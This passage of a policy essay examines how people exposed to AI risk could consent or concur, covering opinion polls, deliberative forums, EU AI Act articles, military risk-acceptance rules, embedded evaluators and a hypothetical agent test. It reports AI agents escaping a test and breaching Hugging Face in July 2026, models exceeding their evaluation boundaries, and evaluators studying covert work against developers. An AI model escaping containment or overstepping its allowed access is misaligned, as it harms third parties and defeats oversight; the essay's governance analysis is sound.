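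The drug trial suggests a compromise. The volunteers know that nobody knows the side effects, and they can take this into account. A person asked about AI might need to understand only who could be hurt, how badly, how much the experts disagree and what would happen if the person refused. This is much less than an engineer knows, and most adults could probably learn it in a day.

The protections are harder to supply, and some exposed people have more of them than others. A chatbot customer, for example, can cancel her subscription, and in the EU the European Commission can order a dangerous model off the market. But Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* questions whether patients and research subjects can meaningfully give or revoke consent when AI is involved, and finds that opting out of unregulated consumer apps is practically impossible.

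A bystander has almost none of these protections. Hugging Face could not withdraw from OpenAI's test, no outside board had to approve the test, and the independent investigators arrived after the breach. Hugging Face could perhaps have recovered its costs, but nobody could be compensated after a catastrophe that killed everyone. The paper on radical ignorance is also about people who have accepted terms, which a bystander has never done. Its argument could justify relying on a bystander's imperfectly informed agreement, but only if someone had asked for that agreement.

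An institution can also reassure people only if they trust it. A Pew survey of US adults in early 2026 found that 67% did not trust the government to regulate AI and 59% did not trust companies to manage it responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). People who distrust the government could hardly agree to a risk based on its assurance that someone had checked it, though distrust doesn't prove that an institution is bad.

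If the institutions were good enough, consent might be mostly unnecessary. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* points out that many medical decisions don't rest on patients' consent, and that hospitals justify them by balancing patients' welfare and fairness. Levinson and Pozen (2026) distinguish legal strategies that strengthen consent from strategies that accommodate its failure, and ask whether either kind is enough. A strict limit on AI risk would accommodate the failure of consent, since it would protect people whether or not they agreed. The institutional argument therefore brings the consent view close to the view that a public authority should decide, though consent still requires a real opportunity to say no.

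### What surveys have found

Surveys suggest that many people would use this opportunity. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that very few Americans wanted faster progress. The poll that accompanied the Statement on Superintelligence, Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that most Americans favored waiting until advanced AI is safe. In two other polls, reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) and Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), about a quarter of people took the possibility of extinction seriously. But a later Pew Research Center survey (2026) found that most Americans also want their country to stay ahead.

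| Survey | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | How fast is AI advancing? | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| Future of Life Institute, 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Should anyone develop superhuman AI? | Never 30%, only once it is confirmed safe and controllable 34% |
| The same poll | The same | Should development pause until safety is proven? | Just under two-thirds in favour |
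| Jain, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | Is AI likely to make humanity extinct? | Likely 27% |
| Roy Morgan, 2–4 October 2025 | 3,543 Australian adults | Does AI present a risk of extinction within 20 years? | Yes 25% |
| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June 2026 | US adults | How important is it for the US to lead in AI? | Extremely or very important about 40%, not too or not at all important 22% |

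The Future of Life Institute campaigns against superintelligence, so its poll deserves some caution, but the results broadly agree with Pew's. The institute is less careful in interpreting them. Its president, Max Tegmark, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently because only 5% of respondents supported the current unregulated development. But someone could want strict rules and still want an American company to build superintelligence first.

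Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* separates the 30% who would never allow superhuman AI from the 34% who would allow it under conditions. The institute, which gives money to the article's publisher, combines the two groups in its headline figure of 64%. Neither group would allow superhuman AI today, but proof of safety would satisfy only the larger one. Anyone seeking public agreement would also have to settle who decides whether the proof is good enough.

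Similarly, almost two-thirds of Australians think AI is moving too fast, according to the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026). The campaign also writes that "most" Australians think the risks outweigh the benefits, but its own figure is 46%.

Asking people about AI in general can miss large differences in how they view its uses. *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023) describes a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute that asked about 17 technologies. People considered 11 of them beneficial, and nine in ten approved of using AI to detect cancer risk. Those with a degree who felt better informed about technology were less likely to see benefits in facial recognition or targeted advertising. Educating the public might therefore not win companies the agreement they hope for.

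### How much risk people say they would accept

Few studies have asked the public what probability of catastrophe they would accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports results from the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, which polled 933 Australians in 2025. Half would not accept even a 1% chance of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. About 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if this cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay.

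These answers are far more cautious than the calculations of what a rational person should accept. Bostrom's formula would permit a risk of up to 33% for 20 extra years of life, even with no benefit to the climate. The respondents may have cared about things the formula leaves out, such as their children or the survival of humanity. They may also have found a 1% chance of a disaster that large alarming without comparing it to anything. The survey data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, but either way they are poor evidence that people would agree to Bostrom's gamble if asked.

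An answer to the question about delay is easy to mistake for consent. Someone who prefers a 0.5% risk in ten years to a 5% risk now has not agreed to run the 0.5% risk, just as a patient who prefers the safer of two operations may want neither.

The answer could also depend on what people hear about deaths during a delay. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die in ten years. If superintelligence could have saved nearly all of them, the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented, because cutting the risk of extinction by 4.5 percentage points saves an average of 360 million of the eight billion people now alive. Many people would find this assumption about superintelligence far-fetched, and others would also count the future generations that extinction would prevent. Still, respondents who had heard the arguments for and against waiting would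 give a more informed answer than those who had heard neither.

Noetel's comparison with aviation needs similar care. He reports that 94% of respondents expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where he puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. This fits Starr's observation that people want stricter limits on risks they did not choose. But it is easy to ask for that much safety when a poll doesn't mention any tradeoffs, and the same people might accept less safety if they learned that it would delay a medicine they needed.

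### Why a poll answer is not consent

A respondent who tells a pollster that a 1% risk is acceptable hasn't given a developer permission to do anything. She has answered a hypothetical question, usually within seconds and without knowing which company would run the risk or how, and a refusal would have had no effect. Her answer also can't waive the rights of the millions of people the pollster didn't call.

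Many poll answers are also too weakly held to treat as decisions. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. Of those who considered extinction likely, more than nine in ten did not list AI. Someone who had seriously concluded that AI would probably end humanity would be unlikely to rank two other issues above it.

Small details of a questionnaire can also affect the answers. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* used a slider that started at 0% to collect people's estimates of the chance of extinction, according to its 2024 questionnaire. Someone with no opinion could easily leave the slider near 0%. The choice of question had a similar effect in the surveys on emergency medical trials.

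Polls are better evidence that the public has not agreed to a risk than that it has. When most respondents want a technology to wait until it is safe, a developer can't plausibly claim that the public has accepted the risk. This holds even if the respondents are badly informed, because the developer needs their consent and they have no duty to give it. Similarly, a surgeon must not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the patient refuses because of a silly rumour.

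This asymmetry is weaker for a whole population, because a patient's refusal mostly affects the patient, while a public refusal of AI would also deny its benefits to people who wanted them. A misinformed majority could do real harm this way, and the reason to inform people who might refuse grows stronger with the harm their refusal would do to others.

### Asking people after they have learned about the risk

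Researchers can partly correct for ignorance by teaching people about a subject before asking what they think. In a deliberative poll, they recruit a sample that resembles the population, provide balanced briefing materials, and let participants question experts and discuss the issues in small groups. They compare participants' answers from before and after to see how opinions changed.

Random selection matters because volunteers can have very unusual views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, while the median AI researcher had answered 5% to a similar question. A developer or campaigner who chose the participants could largely determine the result.

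In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 503 people from nationally representative samples of the United States and India for the largest recent exercise on AI agents. The companies involved were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* explains that academics and civil society groups checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy, and that some answered participants' questions. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial uses. During the deliberation they became open to these uses if agents had safeguards, such as asking the user before completing an action.

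This is encouraging evidence that ordinary people can attach sensible conditions to a risk after hearing about it. However, Stanford's announcement gives no figures for the change, and the risks were mostly to users. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists where users see the most value in agents as one of the forum's guiding questions. Requiring the user's final approval protects her from an unwanted bank transfer, but it does not protect a company whose servers an escaped agent attacks.

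Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* reports that 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in an earlier forum on generative AI, which Meta organised with Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team. The forum's two online sessions covered the principles that should guide how chatbots give advice and interact with people, according to Democracy Technologies. Both forums asked people outside the United States about American companies' products, which no American election does. Neither forum asked whether to run a risk of catastrophe.

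*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, run by Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab in October 2025, used a better design for measuring the effect of information. A group of 202 Americans and another of 52 people from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that help decide matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare. Researchers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people. If a scandal in the news had changed everyone's opinion that month, the control groups' opinions would have changed too, so nobody would have mistaken the change for an effect of the deliberation. A study of catastrophic risk would need similar control groups, because dramatic AI news now arrives every few weeks.

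About 1,000 people helped to draft principles for an AI system in Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, according to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*. Anthropic ran the project with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. Participants could propose rules as well as react to them, so they had a more creative role than poll respondents do. But people can write excellent rules for how a model should behave without agreeing that anyone should build it or consenting to its risks.

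The companies also strongly influence what the public gets to discuss. *Big Tech-Driven Deliberative Projects*, by Malkin and Alnemr, reviews projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that pays for a forum has little reason to ask it whether the company should stop. The sponsors of the 2025 forum have not promised to do what its participants decide. Meta calls the exercise "public consultation", and Cohere says it looks forward to working with other companies on industry standards. In emergency medicine, a consultation of this kind left the decision with the review board. Field Reid and colleagues warn that using participation as a box-ticking exercise can damage the legitimacy of the decision that follows.

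Even a perfect deliberative poll would inform only the people who took part, and the rest of the population would not have agreed to anything. The participants would be judging a risk that other people will also bear, much as the military's user representative does. They would have a clear advantage over an Air Force command that has spent years asking for an aircraft, because people chosen at random usually have less stake in the decision. But the command can withhold a signature that the program needs, while the 503 people in Stanford's forum had no such power over the companies.

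## What a concurrence requirement for AI would have to specify

A law that let people exposed to AI risk, or their representative, withhold agreement would have to specify what triggers the requirement, who concurs, what information they receive, when the developer must ask, what effect a refusal has, and when an agreement expires. These choices depend on one another. For example, a regulator with an absolute veto can't use it against a risk that the developer was allowed to leave out as too small.

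### Laws that already give people a say

Article 61 of the EU's AI Act gives individuals the right to refuse to take part when a developer tests a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, on people before putting it on the market. The developer must first explain the test's purpose, conditions and length, and obtain each participant's informed consent. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason, and they can ask the developer to reverse or disregard the system's decisions about them.

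This is consent in the full sense, but only test participants have to give it, and law enforcement tests are exempt where asking would defeat the purpose. Someone whose computer an escaped agent attacks isn't a participant, so nobody would have to ask her. Under Article 60, a national authority must also approve the test plan. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The Air Force's interim procedure has the same weakness, though silence is easier to excuse there because the general has only a day to reply.

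Two other articles give people less. Article 26(7) requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, but gives them no right to object. Article 27 requires some organizations to assess how a system could harm the groups it is likely to affect, and to send the results to a regulator. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of the affected groups where appropriate, but the article doesn't require it, so a group could remain unaware of an assessment that covers it.

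Neither duty applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 61 belongs to a different chapter of the Act, so the delay presumably doesn't affect it.

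German works councils, which employees elect, have more power than any of these groups. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. Until then, the council can ask a court to stop the employer from introducing the technology.

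In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused a works council's request to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT at work through their own private accounts. The court refused because the employer couldn't see what anyone did in those accounts and so couldn't use them for monitoring. The council had a strong power to refuse, but that power depended on monitoring by the employer, so the council couldn't use it here even if it had other good reasons to worry about ChatGPT.

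### What triggers the requirement

MIL-STD-882E requires the user representative's concurrence only when a risk is rated Serious or High, which can give perverse results when the possible harm is very large. Suppose a developer finds one hazard with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person and another with a 1 in 2 million chance of killing 10,000 people. Both are Catastrophic in severity. The first is Remote in probability, so its risk is Serious and requires concurrence. The second is Improbable, so its risk is only Medium and requires none, even though its expected number of deaths is 50 times as high (0.005 compared with 0.0001).

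A developer could also get below the cut-off by splitting a hazard into parts. If agents have 20 separate ways to escape, each with a probability of 1 in 1.5 million, each route is Improbable, but the chance of escape by at least one is about 1 in 75,000, which is Remote. The law would therefore have to define the hazard as the escape rather than the route, much as it helped to describe the July 2026 hazard as agents reaching the internet.

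Even an honest developer would struggle to show that a catastrophe is Improbable. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So 1,000 tests without an escape would rule out, with 95% confidence, only escape rates above about 3 in 1,000. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without an escape. The tests would also have to resemble real use closely. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research explains that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test.

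One option is to require concurrence for every hazard above a certain severity, regardless of its probability. The military's Catastrophic category would be too broad, because it starts at one death and a popular chatbot could plausibly contribute to one. California's figures for catastrophic risk would cover far fewer cases. But developers can dispute severity too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), points out that the Hugging Face breach hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer could probably have rated the July test below California's figures, but the same test with a later model might far exceed them.

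A law could instead use the result of a capability test, such as the simulated 32-step network attack that Anterola and colleagues propose. An outsider can check such a result without estimating a probability. However, the result depends on how well the testers draw out the model's abilities, and nobody knows it until the model has been run. A trigger based on activity avoids that delay. It could cover any test in which a developer gives agents hacking tools and switches off their safeguards. Whether a developer is doing this is a question of fact. But many harmless tests would need concurrence, and a dangerous new activity would be exempt until lawmakers added it to the list.

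The safest arrangement is probably to require concurrence based on a project's activity or capability, and to waive it for a low probability of harm only if someone outside the company confirms the estimate. The outside assessor would often lack the data to do so, and the requirement would then stay in place, much as missing safety work is a reason to record a higher risk under the military's software rule. This would slow down some safe projects, but it would give developers a reason to collect the evidence.

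### Who concurs

Under MIL-STD-882E, a command equal in rank to the official accepting a risk represents the people exposed to it. Few members of the public exposed to AI risk belong to an organisation of comparable rank, so a law would have to create or choose a representative for them.

A government agency is the most familiar choice. Amodei proposed a version of this in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, qualified third parties would have to test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and an agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The proposal is serious, and the agency could block Amodei's own products. The public would have an indirect role, through the government that runs the agency, and people abroad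 would have none.

Amodei's later essays add little on this point. In September he writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that slower progress would leave more time for public deliberation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, lists five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. None of these is specifically for the people exposed to the risk. But Zvi observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents the five as a minimum, so a legislature could add one. Altman's early idea of an elected governance board would have given the public a more direct role than any of these five.

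A panel of 150 randomly chosen citizens would have less to gain from a release than a company or a ministry that wants economic growth. But its members would need weeks of teaching and would still depend on experts for any engineering question. They would also be unelected, so people who disagreed with the panel could question its right to decide for them.

Owners of computers within a test's reach could give something close to real consent, because they would be accepting a risk to their own property. But they would be hard to list, and some might refuse for bad reasons. A rival AI company, for example, could refuse just to delay a competitor. It would help if a refusal only required the developer to keep its agents away from that owner's systems.

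### Embedded evaluators

One candidate for the role is the outside evaluators that AI companies have already promised to admit. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give them "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

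Anthropic has gone further in keeping the promise. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that by mid-October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories that it fixed in advance, and METR may publicly criticise the redactions without revealing what they hide.

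Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs approval to publish. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers argued in a signed letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess (The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

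OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Their work is useful but much narrower. Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will first look for misbehaviour in a single large training run. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind of model that most of the July breach came from.

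Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length and welcomes the work, but concludes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the research teams and choose which staff they speak to. The magazine isn't neutral, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms largely support this objection.

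These evaluators answer to their own organisations and, as far as their contracts let them publish, to the public. Nobody exposed to the risk appointed them or can dismiss them. None of the published terms lets them stop a test or a release. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for an authority that can order a bank to change its conduct. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

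Even a fully independent evaluator with a veto would provide expert judgment rather than the agreement of the people exposed to the risk. Under a concurrence rule, evaluators would be most useful because they could tell whoever decides whether to concur what the company knows.

### What they see, and when the developer asks

The military's user representative takes part throughout a system's life, so it should already know the hazards when it is asked to concur. An outsider to an AI company knows much less at the start, and the company has good reasons to withhold some information. In November METR published a separate study of the speed of Anthropic's progress, based on internal data and interviews. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that "we redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the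 details were commercially sensitive and could help others move faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

This argument justifies keeping details from the public, but not from the people who have to concur. The same information is often both a trade secret and evidence about risk, according to a source quoted by Reuters in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. A law could let those who concur see everything relevant in confidence. The public would get a summary and a list of what the company withheld, but would have to trust a decision they couldn't fully check. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 relies on summaries alone. From 2028, it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them,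 according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Hugging Face couldn't use a summary of whether a company followed its own rules to judge how well the company had isolated its agents.

People without technical training also need help to use the information they receive. German law treats an outside expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess an AI system, and the employer pays for the expert. A citizens' panel would need at least the same support.

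The timing of concurrence matters as much as access. MIL-STD-882E requires acceptance before each event that exposes people to a known hazard, including tests. Amodei's comparison with the FAA suggests inspecting models before they ship, as regulators do with aircraft. That inspection would have come too late for Hugging Face, because the research model behind most of the breach was never meant for sale. Organizations other than developers also run risky tests. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of their evaluations. A requirement to seek concurrence before tests should therefore cover whoever runs them.

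Asking before every test would be slow, since a developer may run many in a week. A standing agreement could cover all tests of a certain kind under fixed conditions, such as two independent barriers between the agents and the internet. This would avoid most of the delay, but developers would have an incentive to define the permitted kind as broadly as possible. Asking before training starts would give people the earliest chance to refuse, but nobody would yet know exactly what the model will be able to do, so people would have to guess at the risk.

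### What a refusal does and when agreement lapses

If the military's user representative refuses to concur, the official cannot accept the risk, but the aircraft may still fly. For AI, a law could make a refusal stop the test or release completely. This would give exposed people the most protection, but it is easier to accept for a test than for a finished medicine-discovery model, where delay would lead to deaths. The law could instead let someone override the refusal, but it matters greatly who that is. Congress overrode Nevada's veto with votes from states that wanted to get rid of their nuclear waste. A neutral board like the German one would be fairer, if the two sides could agree on a chair.

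The weakest option is to let the developer proceed after publishing its reasons. This does little to deter a developer that doesn't mind criticism, but it might still deter one that is about to sell shares or needs its staff's goodwill.

Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more information held up other models. Zico Kolter, who leads the committee, reported no pushback. This is encouraging evidence that a developer can tolerate refusals, but the committee belongs to OpenAI's own board, and the public doesn't know which models it delayed or why. The committee also didn't prevent the July test.

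An agreement has to lapse at some point because the risk changes. According to AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, the military must renew an acceptance when the system, its use or its environment changes, or when later mishaps or user reports change the estimated risk. If this rule were applied strictly to AI, a developer would need a new agreement whenever it updated a model, gave the model a new tool or moved it to a different test environment. Most updates are harmless, so a law would need to list the changes that require a new agreement, such as giving a model internet access or weakening its safeguards.

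A time limit is simpler. The EU already limits real-world tests under Article 60 to six months, extendable once by another six. But METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, a six-month agreement now covers about as much change as a one-year agreement did then. An agreement should probably also lapse as soon as an incident contradicts what the developer told people, as the escape in May 2026 would have done.

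### One release under three versions of the rule

Suppose a developer, Alder, has built Wren, an AI agent that maintains company networks. Alder wants to run 500 copies of Wren for a week in March, with their safeguards switched off, to see how well they can break into computers. The test would use copies of Alder's own systems and live connections to 12 other companies, with a single server separating the whole setup from the open internet. Alder estimates the chance of an escape at less than one in a million. It also wants to start selling Wren in June. In this example, both the test and the release require concurrence regardless of Alder's risk estimate, and a refusal blocks either one.

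If a regulator has to concur, its engineers can examine the server and ask what happens if it fails. They would probably refuse until Alder added a second barrier, which might take three weeks. In June they could allow the release on condition that Wren asks the customer before it touches anything outside the customer's own network. A hospital abroad that criminals might attack with Wren's help would have no influence on either decision.

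If a citizens' panel had to concur, 150 randomly chosen residents would spend four weekends learning about Wren. That would delay a one-week test by about a month, and the members would have to take an expert's word on whether the server was secure. They are better placed to judge the release, which depends partly on whether cheaper and more reliable networks are worth some extra danger from criminals. Suppose they vote 90 to 60 in favour. The release goes ahead if the law requires a majority, but not if it requires two-thirds (100 votes). The choice of voting rule could therefore decide the outcome, as the choice of community did in the Florida Keys.

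If the owners of exposed systems have to concur before a test, Alder must list them. It can't list everyone on the internet, so it has to make an escape much less likely before it can plausibly claim that only the 12 connected companies are exposed. Eleven agree, but the twelfth, a hospital, refuses, so Alder disconnects it before running the test. The refusal binds Alder but doesn't affect the other companies. This version has no role in June because nobody can list the owners whom a customer might use Wren to attack.

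| | Regulator | Citizens' panel | Owners of exposed systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| March test | Stopped until Alder adds a second barrier | About a month's delay, with experts judging the server | Goes ahead without the hospital |
| June release | Allowed with a condition | Depends on the voting rule | Not covered |
| Closeness to consent | An official decides for the exposed | A sample of the public decides for the rest | Owners consent for their own systems, but not for the people whose data they hold |
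| Who has no say | People abroad | People abroad, and residents outside the panel | Anyone Alder does not list |
| Main cost | Industry may influence the regulator | Time, and dependence on experts | Finding the owners, and refusals by rivals |

If the law had copied the military matrix instead, Alder's own estimate would have put an escape in the Improbable category and the risk at Medium or lower. Alder could then have run the March test without asking any of the three.

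The versions also work better together. A regulator could check the isolation before a test while the owners of connected systems kept the right to stay out. A citizens' panel could meet once a year to set conditions for a class of releases, and the regulator could apply them to each model. Alder would then lose days rather than weeks in June. But the panel would have agreed to Wren before Alder had built it, and someone would have to reconvene the panel if Wren turned out to be more dangerous than the models the members had in mind.
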